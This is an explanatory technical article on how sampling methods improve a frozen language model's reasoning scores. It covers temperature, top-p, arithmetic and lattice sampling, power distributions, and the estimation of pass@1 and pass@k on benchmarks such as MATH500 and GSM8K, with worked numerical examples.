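# Improving a Language Model's Reasoning Through Sampling Alone, and How the Gains Are Measured

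## How language models produce answers and how the answers are scored

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. A sampling procedure turns those probabilities into words. Developers can change a model's answers by training it further, which alters its weights (the billions of numbers inside the network), or by leaving the weights frozen and changing only the sampling. Changing the sampling requires no training and can make a large difference. Karan and Du (2025) report in *Reasoning with Sampling* that one frozen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 49.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems with ordinary sampling and 74.8% with a sampler they designed.

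Both runs used the same network, so the new sampler can only have drawn on probabilities that the model already supplied. It is much less clear whether its output still follows the model's own distribution in any useful sense, or whether the gain matches what further training would have achieved. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from small open models, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for the largest systems.

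### From next-token probabilities to a whole response

A model reads and writes text as tokens, such as words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks, from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. At each step the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The sampler picks one token and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the sampler picks a special end token or reaches a length limit.

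The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.36. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to the problems above averaged 600 tokens, and if each token had probability 0.9, a response of that length would have a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸. Any single long response is improbable, so what matters is its probability relative to other responses. The probability of a final *answer* is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that end in that answer, and there may be an enormous number of them.

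Ordinary sampling picks each token with the probability the model gives it. By the product rule, it also draws each whole response with the probability the model gives that response.

### Greedy decoding, temperature and top-p

Most practical samplers deliberately depart from those probabilities. Greedy decoding removes the randomness by always taking the most probable next token, but this does not guarantee the most probable response. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that a greedy choice can miss a high-probability continuation that follows a lower-probability token. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely endings, while token B has probability 0.4 and leads to one ending with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding takes A and produces a response with probability 0.06, even though the response through B has probability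 0.36.

Temperature is a dial between greedy decoding and ordinary sampling, and it also turns the other way. The sampler divides every logit by a number T before applying the softmax, which is the same as raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is again 1. At T = 0.5, for example, the sampler squares the probabilities. With three candidate tokens:

| Token | T = 1 (ordinary) | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | T = 2 |
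|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.658 | 0.866 | 0.415 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.237 | 0.112 | 0.322 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.263 |

As T approaches 0, A takes everything and the procedure becomes greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With p = 0.75 and the ordinary probabilities in the table, it keeps A and B, at 0.625 and 0.375, and never picks C. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced the method in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) after finding that ordinary sampling from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced incoherent text. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together likely enough that sampling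 regularly picked one. Searching for the most probable text instead produced bland passages that looped.

Holtzman and colleagues studied open-ended writing, but the tail of unlikely tokens matters at least as much in a long calculation. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being an error that ruins the solution, a 600-token solution has a 45% chance of containing at least one such error. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) noted that the models of the time had no mechanism for correcting their own errors, so a solution that went wrong rarely recovered. Newer models sometimes correct their mistakes, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Sampling more conservatively can therefore raise a score even though the model itself hasn't changed.

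It also means that a model's score is ambiguous without the sampler settings. For instance, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled all their models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. These settings are common, but they already differ noticeably from ordinary sampling.

### Base models and reinforcement learning

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the base version of GPT-4 this way. Developers usually follow pretraining with instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests and good replies, and many then add reinforcement learning.

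For mathematics and programming, the reinforcement learning can use problems with checkable answers. The model produces responses to a problem, and a program gives each response a reward of 1 if the final answer is right (or the code passes its tests) and 0 if not. Training then adjusts the model's weights to raise the expected reward, producing an RL model.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the tokens in above-average responses more probable and those in below-average responses less probable, within limits on how far the model may move in one update. Shao and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned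 model and scored responses with a trained reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the version with a simple right-or-wrong reward.

In a group of eight responses with two correct, the average reward is 0.25, each correct response gets a score of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem in that round. GRPO can only reward correct responses that the model already produces occasionally, which is one reason to suspect that the training makes existing ability more reliable without adding new ability. This is not proof, because what a model learns from easier problems might help it solve harder ones.

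### Pass@1 and pass@k

A single accuracy figure cannot distinguish new ability from greater reliability, so the dispute involves two measures, pass@1 and pass@k. Pass@1 is the expected share of problems that a model solves with a single response. Pass@k is the expected share for which at least one of k responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

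*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems that its model, Codex, solved with probabilities 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average chance of solving a problem in one try, called pass@1, is 0.36. With 100 tries, the model is almost certain to solve each of the first two at least once and has a 39% chance of solving the third, so the average pass@100 is 0.80. If further training raised the middle probability from 0.17 to 0.8 but lowered the smallest from 0.005 to zero, pass@1 would rise to 0.57 because the model would solve the middle problem more reliably, but pass@100 would fall to 0.67 because it could no longer solve the hardest one.

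Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Their RL models beat the starting models at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. The starting models were base models for mathematics and mostly instruction-tuned models for code and for problems with images. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL counterpart by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Shao and colleagues had seen a hint of this pattern in 2024, when GRPO improved majority-vote accuracy but left pass@k unchanged.

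At large k a model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning on the hardest problems by hand. Their base model had solved 25 of the hardest grade-school problems, and for 24 of these at least one response had correct reasoning throughout. Lucky guessing is therefore a poor explanation on those problems, though they are easy by the field's standards. The dispute continues, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title.

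Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from a finite sample. They draw N responses to a problem, with N at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all k-sized subsets that contain no correct response. With N = 10, c = 2 and k = 3, there are 120 possible subsets and 56 of them contain only wrong responses, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 0.533. When k = 1 the formula reduces to c/N, the plain success rate.

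Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate directly into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which here gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, produces estimates that are too low on average. This bias arises because chance errors in the observed rate do not cancel once the formula raises them to a power. The subset formula is unbiased, and Chen and colleagues used it with N = 200 for values of k up to 100.

They also found that the best temperature depends on k. For one small version of Codex, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied answers raise the chance that at least one of many tries is correct. Comparing two models at one shared temperature can therefore favor either one, depending on k.

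Scoring by pass@k requires a way to recognize a correct response, such as an answer key. A user without one needs a rule for choosing among the responses. Majority vote, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced under the name self-consistency, samples several responses and returns the most frequent final answer. Best-of-N samples N responses and returns the one that scores highest on some measure. Cobbe and colleagues, for example, used a trained model to rank 100 solutions to each problem. Neither method can return a correct answer that is absent from the sample, so neither can score higher than pass@N on the same N responses.

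### The test sets

Six test sets recur throughout this literature.

| Test set | Size | Task | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 problems | Competition mathematics | Match with the known final answer |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 questions | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | Match with the correct option |
| HumanEval | 164 problems | Short Python functions | Unit tests |
| AIME | 30 problems a year | Harder competition mathematics | Match with a whole-number answer |
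| GSM8K | 1,319 test problems | Grade-school word problems | Match with the known final answer |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 prompts | General requests to an assistant | A language model as judge |

MATH500 is a standard test of 500 problems from the MATH collection, which has 12,500 problems, 5,000 of them for testing. Lightman and colleagues wanted more material for training a reward model, so they moved 4,500 of the test problems into their training data and kept the remaining 500 for evaluation. These 500 problems span seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

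GPQA is a set of 448 questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that the answers would be hard to look up. Rein and Bowman (2023) report in *GPQA* that people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. The Diamond subset contains the 198 highest-quality questions. Each question has four options, so a weak model's score should be compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing, not with zero.

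Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because public code already contained solutions to many existing exercises. Each problem has 7.7 unit tests on average, and a response must pass all of them. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Papers usually give the year, as in AIME24. Each year's contest has 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

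Cobbe and colleagues commissioned the problems in GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic to solve. The test portion has 1,319 problems, according to *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024).

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a judge model instead of an answer key. The judge, GPT-4-turbo, compares each response with one that GPT-4-turbo wrote to the same prompt, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. In the original AlpacaEval, longer responses won more often. To correct for this, version 2.0 fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's preference from the prompt, the tested model and the difference in length, then computes the win rate as if the lengths were equal. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that this correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from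 0.93 to 0.98.

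## What it means to preserve a model's distribution, and what exact preservation can gain

Freezing a model's weights fixes the probabilities the network supplies, but a sampler can use them in many ways. Two methods can leave the weights alone and still produce output with almost nothing in common, so it means little to say that a method keeps the model unchanged. It is more precise to say that the method preserves the model's distribution over responses, but even that can mean at least four things.

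### Four senses of preservation

Exact preservation is the strictest form. It requires each response in a batch, considered on its own, to have the same probability as under ordinary sampling. If the model gives a response probability 0.36, that response appears in the first position of a batch 36% of the time, and in the fifth position equally often. The responses in a batch can still depend on one another, and any gain from exact preservation comes from how that dependence is chosen.

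Reweighting is looser because the sampler changes how probable the responses are, though it uses only the model's own probabilities. Temperature is the familiar example. Another is the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole response to a power. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) defines both and notes that sharpening each token separately doesn't generally approximate sharpening whole responses well.

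A sampler can also leave every next-token probability alone and change the text that the model continues, for example by adding an instruction or writing the first few words of the reply. Each response is then an exact draw from the model's distribution given the new prefix, which may be very different from its distribution given the original prompt.

Finally, an outside signal can influence which tokens or responses are selected. The signal might come from a second language model, a trained reward model or a measure of how similar two texts are. The frozen model still proposes the text, but any improvement may be due to the outside information.

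Most familiar methods fit somewhere in this scheme:

| Method | Best description | Effect on the model's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | Exact preservation | None |
| Temperature other than 1 | Reweighting | Every response stays possible, with a different probability |
| Greedy decoding | Reweighting at its limit | One response receives all the probability |
| Top-k and top-p | Reweighting | Some responses become impossible |
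| Added instruction or opening words | Changed prefix | The model continues a different text |
| Majority vote | Exact draws, then reweighting of answers | Common answers become more common |
| Best-of-N with a trained scorer | Exact draws, then an outside signal | Responses that the scorer prefers become more common |

Top-k sampling, a simpler alternative to top-p, keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares choosing a token to throwing a dart at a segment of length 1, divided into one piece per token, with each piece as long as its token's probability. Truncation removes the smallest pieces and stretches the rest to fill the segment.

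This adjustment is small at any one step but adds up over a long response. A response becomes impossible if even one of its tokens falls in the discarded part. If top-p discarded just 1% of the probability at every step, only about one in 400 ordinary 600-token responses would remain possible. Top-p also scales up the remaining probabilities by different amounts at different steps, so the responses that remain possible don't keep their relative probabilities. Top-p still counts as reweighting, because it uses the model's own probabilities to choose which tokens to discard, but it is far from exact preservation.

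Majority vote draws each response exactly from the model's distribution, but the answer it returns doesn't follow that distribution. Suppose a model answers a problem with 12 in 60% of responses and with 15 in the other 40%. A vote among three independent responses returns 12 about 65% of the time, and a vote among 101 returns it about 98% of the time.

Helcig and Jaggi (2026), in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, give a formula that separates changes to single responses from changes to how they relate. Let P be the joint distribution of K responses, P_i the distribution of response i by itself, and p the model's own distribution. Then

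KL(P ‖ p × … × p) = [KL(P_1 ‖ p) + … + KL(P_K ‖ p)] + KL(P ‖ P_1 × … × P_K)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are the same. The left side is the total departure from K independent draws. The bracketed sum measures how much the individual responses have changed, and the last term measures how strongly they depend on one another. Exact preservation makes the bracketed sum zero but does not restrict the last term.

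A sampler can preserve the distribution of each response while changing how often responses agree. If a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, two independent responses agree half the time. If the sampler instead flips one fair coin to choose the first response and returns the opposite as the second, the two never agree, but each is still "yes" exactly half the time.

### Why exact preservation cannot change pass@1

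Take one problem, and let c be the probability that an ordinary response solves it. Draw k responses with any exactly preserving sampler, and let X_i equal 1 if response i is correct and 0 if not. Each response has the model's own distribution, so the expected value of every X_i is c. The expected success rate of the batch is therefore

E[(X_1 + … + X_k) / k] = (E[X_1] + … + E[X_k]) / k = kc / k = c

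The first step is linearity of expectation, which holds even when the variables depend on one another. Therefore, no arrangement of the batch can change the expected value. The same is true of the average over a whole test set.

Karan and Du's sampler raised single-response accuracy (pass@1) by about 25 percentage points, so it cannot exactly preserve the model's distribution. Any method that improves pass@1 has to change the probabilities of responses, the prefix, or the source of information.

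However, dependence between responses can make the measurement of pass@1 more precise. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply a formula from survey statistics: if the average correlation between the correctness of two responses is ρ, then n responses estimate c as precisely as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. They treat ρ as zero or positive, and a positive ρ reduces precision. A sampler designed to spread its responses out can make ρ negative. If c = 0.1 and no two of eight responses are ever correct together, ρ is about −0.11, and the eight responses estimate c as precisely as 36 independent ones.

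### The ceiling on pass@k

Pass@k depends on whether correct responses fall in the same batch or in different ones, so dependence between responses can change it. It still has a limit. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Each response is correct with probability c, so

pass@k ≤ min(1, kc)

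At the other extreme, a sampler could draw one response and return it k times. Each response would still follow the model's distribution exactly, but pass@k would be only c. Independent sampling falls in between, at 1 − (1 − c)^k.

For c = 0.1 and k = 8, independent sampling gives a pass@8 of 57%, and the ceiling is 80%. Both average 0.8 correct responses per batch. With independent sampling, 43% of batches contain no correct responses, 38% contain exactly one, and 19% contain two or more. The extra correct responses in those batches add nothing to pass@8. A sampler at the ceiling never puts two correct responses in the same batch, so 80% of its batches contain one and 20% contain none.

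The possible gain varies a lot with the difficulty of the problem. For k = 8:

| Single-response success c | Independent pass@8 | Ceiling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 8% | 0.3 points |
| 0.05 | 33.7% | 40% | 6.3 points |
| 0.10 | 57.0% | 80% | 23.0 points |
| 0.125 | 65.6% | 100% | 34.4 points |
| 0.30 | 94.2% | 100% | 5.8 points |
| 0.50 | 99.6% | 100% | 0.4 points |

Helcig and Jaggi's proof explains why the gain peaks in the middle. Below c = 1/k, the difference between the ceiling and independent sampling is kc − 1 + (1 − c)^k, which grows with c. Above that point, the ceiling stays at 100% while the success rate of independent sampling keeps rising, so the difference shrinks. The gain on any problem is therefore largest at c = 1/k, where it equals (1 − 1/k)^k. This is 34.9 points for ten responses, and it is below 1/e, or about 36.8 points, for any number of responses.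 Helcig and Jaggi point out that a sampler that gains more than this must have changed the distribution of its single responses.

Very hard problems gain almost nothing, because their correct responses are so rare that independent draws hardly ever duplicate them. A problem with c = 0 stays unsolved. The ceiling applies to each problem, not to a test set's average. If a model always solves 10% of problems and never solves the rest, its pass@1 and pass@8 are both 10%, whatever the sampler does.

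Bay and Yearick prove that correlation between attempts always lowers pass@k compared with independent draws, assuming that the attempts could continue indefinitely and that their order doesn't matter. Together, these assumptions force the correlation to be zero or positive. A sampler that plans a batch of fixed size can produce negative correlation, so the result doesn't rule out gains from such a sampler.

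### Arithmetic sampling: one random number for a whole response

Beating independent sampling requires a practical way to coordinate responses without changing the distribution of any individual response. *Arithmetic Sampling* (Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2023) provides one, borrowed from arithmetic coding, a data-compression method. It draws a single random number u between 0 and 1 and uses it for the entire response, whereas ordinary sampling draws a new random number for every token.

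At each step, the sampler lays the possible next tokens along the segment from 0 to 1, with lengths equal to their probabilities, and picks the token whose piece contains the number. It then rescales: it subtracts the start of that piece and divides by its length, which gives a new number between 0 and 1 for the next step. Here is an example with u = 0.62 and a vocabulary of A, B, C and an end token:

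| Step | Number | Pieces of the segment | Choice | Rescaled number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | A 0–0.5, B 0.5–0.8, C 0.8–1 | B | (0.62 − 0.5) / 0.3 = 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | A 0–0.25, B 0.25–0.75, C 0.75–1 | B | (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | A 0–0.1, B 0.1–0.2, end 0.2–1 | end | none needed |

On the original scale, the three choices correspond to nested intervals. The first B narrows the range to 0.5–0.8, the second B to 0.575–0.725, and the end token to 0.605–0.725. The last interval has length 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12, which is exactly the probability of the response. Every possible response has such an interval, and together the intervals fill the segment without overlapping. If u is equally likely to fall anywhere in the segment, each response is therefore sampled with exactly the probability the model gives it. The sampler doesn't have to list the responses, and the computation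 is essentially the same as in ordinary sampling.

Responses with the same opening sit next to each other on the segment, so numbers that are far apart tend to produce responses that begin differently. Decoding N evenly spaced numbers therefore tends to produce varied responses, but Vilnis and colleagues show that this on its own does not preserve the model's distribution. For example, if the model gives answer A probability 0.6 and answer B probability 0.4, a sampler that draws one response using the midpoint, 0.5, always returns A.

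To fix this, they add the same random shift to every number, wrapping around from 1 to 0 when a number runs off the end. Each number on its own is then equally likely to be anywhere on the segment, so each response is an exact draw from the model's distribution. The numbers also keep their spacing, so among N responses, no opening with a probability below 1/(N + 1) can appear twice. Once the shift is chosen, separate machines can decode the numbers without communicating, whereas search methods that avoid duplicates have to compare partial responses at every step.

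Vilnis and colleagues tested the method on translation. It more than halved the standard deviation of their estimates of the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation. When they scored each set by its best translation, the method closed up to 63% of the gap between independent sampling and beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step. The method also works on top of temperature, top-k or top-p, but it then exactly preserves the adjusted distribution rather than the model's own.

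### QuasiMoTTo's shifted lattice

QuasiMoTTo, a sampler from 2026, brings this idea to pass@k on reasoning problems. Its main version draws one random shift Δ and decodes k numbers

u_i = (Δ + i/k) mod 1, for i = 0, 1, …, k − 1

where "mod 1" means wrapping around at the end of the segment. With k = 8 and Δ = 0.07, the numbers are 0.07, 0.195, 0.32 and so on up to 0.945. Such an evenly spaced set is called a lattice. Vilnis and colleagues used a spacing of 1/(N + 1), which leaves one gap twice as wide as the others. QuasiMoTTo's spacing of 1/k makes all the gaps equal.

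Suppose that c = 0.1 and that the correct responses fill a single interval of length 0.1. The eight numbers are 0.125 apart, so at most one can land in the interval. One lands there for 80% of shifts, so pass@8 reaches its ceiling of 80%. If the correct responses instead filled two intervals of length 0.05 that began 0.125 apart, the lattice would hit both or miss both, and pass@8 would be 40%, well below the 57% from independent draws. If they were scattered across many tiny intervals, the lattice would probably do about as well as independent sampling. Each response is guaranteed to follow the model's distribution exactly, but whether pass@k improves depends on where the correct responses lie.

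QuasiMoTTo also tests two other ways of spreading the numbers. The stratified version cuts the segment into k equal parts and draws a random number within each. The Sobol version uses a sequence designed to cover a many-dimensional space evenly, with one dimension for each token position, so it spreads the choices at each position rather than whole responses. Both allow more randomness than the lattice, where only the single shift is random.

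The developers compared the samplers on four kinds of puzzle that a program can check:

| Task | What the model must produce | Model | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | An arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target | Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base, fine-tuned | 32 tokens |
| Maze | A list of moves from start to finish | Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base, fine-tuned | 32 tokens |
| Sudoku | A completed 9 × 9 grid | Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base, fine-tuned | 280 tokens |
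| 1D-ARC | The result of a rule inferred from examples of number rows | Qwen3.5-2B-Base | 280 tokens |

On all four tasks, the lattice had a higher pass@k than independent sampling at every k tested. It needed 25% to 47% fewer responses to reach the same pass@k, and it was often very close to the ceiling. The other two versions also saved responses, but fewer. These savings are about what we would expect from the arithmetic. For example, on a problem with c = 0.1, a sampler at the ceiling needs six responses to match the 57% that independent sampling reaches with eight.

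The comparison kept the model, prompt and temperature the same, so the gain can only plausibly have come from how the batch was coordinated. It is less certain that the result would carry over to ordinary mathematical reasoning, because the models are smaller than most in this field and three of the four were first trained on 50,000 solved examples. They needed this training because off-the-shelf models had almost no chance of producing a correct solution. Only 1D-ARC used a base model directly. All the runs used top-p 0.95, so the sampler exactly preserved a truncated version of each model's distribution.

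Response length may matter most. Eight evenly spaced numbers make the responses diverge within the first few uncertain tokens, and after that the lattice has little effect on them. Those early tokens may determine much of a 32-token answer, but only the opening word of a 600-token solution, such as "First" or "Let's". QuasiMoTTo acknowledges that long reasoning would require a way to spread responses across different *kinds* of solution, which calls for a measure of meaning.

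*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* tests that approach, but its method, PoolDPP, does not preserve the model's distribution exactly. PoolDPP draws a pool of candidate responses and converts each one to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then favors sets in which each response is probable and the embeddings point in different directions. The embeddings usually come from a separate model, which makes them an outside signal. The paper also tries the language model's own internal activations, which are a borderline case because they come from the frozen model but are not probabilities.

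With Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on GSM8K, PoolDPP produced clearly more diverse sets of ten solutions, but its pass@10 was 0.915, compared with 0.925 for the best ordinary temperature setting. At its most diverse setting, the share of individual solutions that were correct fell from 0.682 to 0.502. The embeddings barely distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning, so the method had no way to choose solutions that differed in whether their reasoning was correct.

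### Measuring pass@k when responses are correlated

The subset formula for pass@k requires every subset of k responses to be statistically equivalent to a fresh batch of k. This holds for independent draws but not for a lattice, because eight numbers picked at random from a lattice of 16 are usually not evenly spaced, as a fresh lattice of eight would be.

In the earlier problem, the correct responses fill one interval of length 0.1. A lattice of 16 numbers has a spacing of 0.0625, so it hits the interval once for 40% of shifts and twice for the other 60%. The standard subset formula for pass@8 gives 0.5 after one hit and 0.767 after two, which average to 0.66. The correct value for a lattice of eight is 0.80, so the formula would understate the improvement over independent sampling by more than half.

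QuasiMoTTo uses evenly spaced subsets instead of arbitrary ones. Taking every second number from a lattice of 16 gives two lattices of eight, one starting from the first number and one from the second. Each has a uniformly random shift, because adding a fixed amount to a uniformly random shift and wrapping around leaves it uniform. Each half is therefore distributed exactly like a fresh lattice of eight. The estimate of pass@8 is the share of the two halves that contain a correct response.

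In the example, two hits always land on neighboring numbers, so each half gets one and the estimate is 1. A single hit lands in only one half, so the estimate is 0.5. The average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, which is the correct value. The same method works for any batch whose size is a power of two. For example, a lattice of 64 yields eight lattices of eight, or 16 lattices of four. For the stratified version, the estimator cuts the numbers into consecutive blocks and picks one number at random from each.

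### The effect on majority votes

Votes also depend on the joint distribution of the responses. Suppose 60% of a model's responses to a problem are correct, the other 40% all give the same wrong answer, and each answer's responses fill one interval. A majority vote over five independent responses is right 68% of the time. A lattice of five always puts exactly three numbers in the correct interval, so its vote is always right. If only 40% of the responses were correct, the independent vote would be right 32% of the time and the lattice vote would never be right. Spreading the responses evenly makes the vote more likely to match the model's most common answer, which helps only when that answer is correct.

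On easier mathematics it usually is, and some evidence of a benefit predates QuasiMoTTo. *Quasi-Random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models* (Amballa, Parashar and colleagues, 2024) compared majority votes among 40 responses under arithmetic sampling and independent sampling. On GSM8K, arithmetic sampling raised accuracy by 4.75 percentage points for Gemma-7B and 3.25 for Llama-2-7B. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the gains were only 0.1 and 1.05 points. Amballa and colleagues suggest that open-ended problems benefit more from varied reasoning than questions with five fixed options do.

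The size of the GSM8K gains is a little surprising. With enough votes, both samplers must settle on the same most common answer, so any advantage should eventually disappear, and 40 votes is already a fair number. The baseline was also somewhat weak at smaller vote counts, because the experiment drew those votes with replacement from the pool of 40 independent responses, so the same response could be counted more than once. The models are older, and the result needs repeating on current ones before anyone relies on it.

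### What a pass@k gain is worth without a checker

A higher pass@k is directly useful when a checker can recognize a correct response. Unit tests can sometimes do this for code, and a proof assistant can do it for formal mathematics. It is also useful when a task allows several submissions and counts only the best. *Best-of-Majority*, by Di, Ji and colleagues, studies this setting, where a system may submit up to k responses to each prompt.

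Reinforcement learning is another case, because a group of responses that are all wrong gives GRPO no training signal. With c = 0.1 and groups of eight, 43% of groups are all wrong under independent sampling, compared with 20% for a sampler at the ceiling. When QuasiMoTTo supplied the responses for GRPO training on mazes and Sudoku, the model reached the same pass@1 in half as many training steps. The problems had been limited to those the model solved at most an eighth of the time, where the method should help most. The correlation between responses also slightly biases GRPO's comparison of each response with its group, which may be why the stratified version trained better than the lattice.

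Without a checker, the value of the gain depends on how the system chooses its answer. If it picks a response from the batch at random, its answer is correct with probability c, the same as if it had drawn a single response. For example, at the ceiling with c = 0.1 and k = 8, 80% of batches contain exactly one correct response. A random pick from one of those batches is correct one time in eight, so the overall probability of a correct answer is 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1.

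A vote can do worse when pass@k goes up, because it relies on duplicate correct responses, which add nothing to pass@k. In the same problem, if no two wrong responses ever give the same answer, two correct responses are enough to win the vote. Independent sampling produces at least two in 19% of batches. A lone correct response can also win an eight-way tie, which brings the independent vote's success rate to about 23%. A sampler at the ceiling never produces two correct responses, so its vote can win only through such a tie. It succeeds 10% of the time, even though the sampler's pass@8 is 80%, compared with 57% for independent sampling.

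Real models often generate a correct answer that majority voting fails to select. Bay and Yearick analyzed a public set of 256 responses to each MATH500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. At least one response was correct on 88% of the problems, but majority-vote accuracy leveled off at 45%, and it had nearly reached that level by 64 responses. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, with 10,000 responses per problem, the corresponding figures were 100% and 87%. A better-coordinated batch would reach the higher figure with fewer responses, but it would not close the gap between the two.

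Helcig and Jaggi's experiments show both outcomes with one method. They used LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which starts with a fully masked response and fills in tokens over many steps. Their sampler generates ten responses together and lowers the score of any token that other responses have already placed at the same position. This changes the distribution of each response as well as the dependence between responses, so it doesn't exactly preserve the model's distribution. On GSM8K, the share of problems with at least one correct response rose from 89.7% to 93.5%, and the accuracy of the vote rose from 77.1% to 79.1%. On MATH, the share with at least one correct response rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, but the accuracy of the vote went from 40.1% to 40.0%.

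## Sharpening the distribution over whole answers

No exactly preserving sampler can raise pass@1, so a method that improves it using only the model's own probabilities has to reweight the responses. Temperature does this one token at a time. Karan and Du proposed reweighting complete responses instead: raise the probability of each one to a power α greater than 1, then rescale so that the total is again 1. This gives the power distribution,

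π(x) = p(x)^α / Z

where p(x) is the model's probability for response x, and Z is the sum of p(y)^α over every possible response y. At α = 4, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The ranking of the responses stays the same, but the gaps between them widen.

### A sum of powers and a power of a sum

Sampling at temperature 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but it produces a different distribution because it rescales them at every token, while the power distribution rescales only once, over complete responses.

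Suppose a model writes two-token responses made of `a` and `b`, with probabilities of 0.44 for `ab`, 0.28 for `ba`, 0.28 for `bb` and 0 for `aa`. (Karan and Du use a similar example, but their probabilities add up to only 0.90.) With α = 2, low-temperature sampling squares the first-token probabilities, 0.44 for `a` and 0.56 for `b`, so 38% of its responses start with `a`. Power sampling squares the probabilities of the whole responses, which gives 0.194 for `ab` and 0.078 each for `ba` and `bb`, so 55% of its responses start with `a`.

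| Response | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 44% | 38% | 55% |
| ba | 28% | 31% | 22% |
| bb | 28% | 31% | 22% |

Low-temperature sampling has made the most probable response *less* likely than it was under ordinary sampling. In general, the two methods give a candidate for the next token these relative weights:

- power distribution: Σ p(text so far, token, continuation)^α
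- low temperature: [Σ p(text so far, token, continuation)]^α

Both expressions sum over all possible continuations, but the first raises each term to a power before adding, while the second adds the terms and then raises the total to a power. Low-temperature sampling bases b's weight on the combined probability of its two endings, even though any one response can have only one of them.

The difference can be large. Suppose one token leads to a single certain ending and a rival leads to 16 equally likely endings. According to a formula that Karan and Du derive, power sampling at α = 4 is more likely to choose the first token even if the rival is almost eight times as probable under the original model. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) shows that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for two-token responses.

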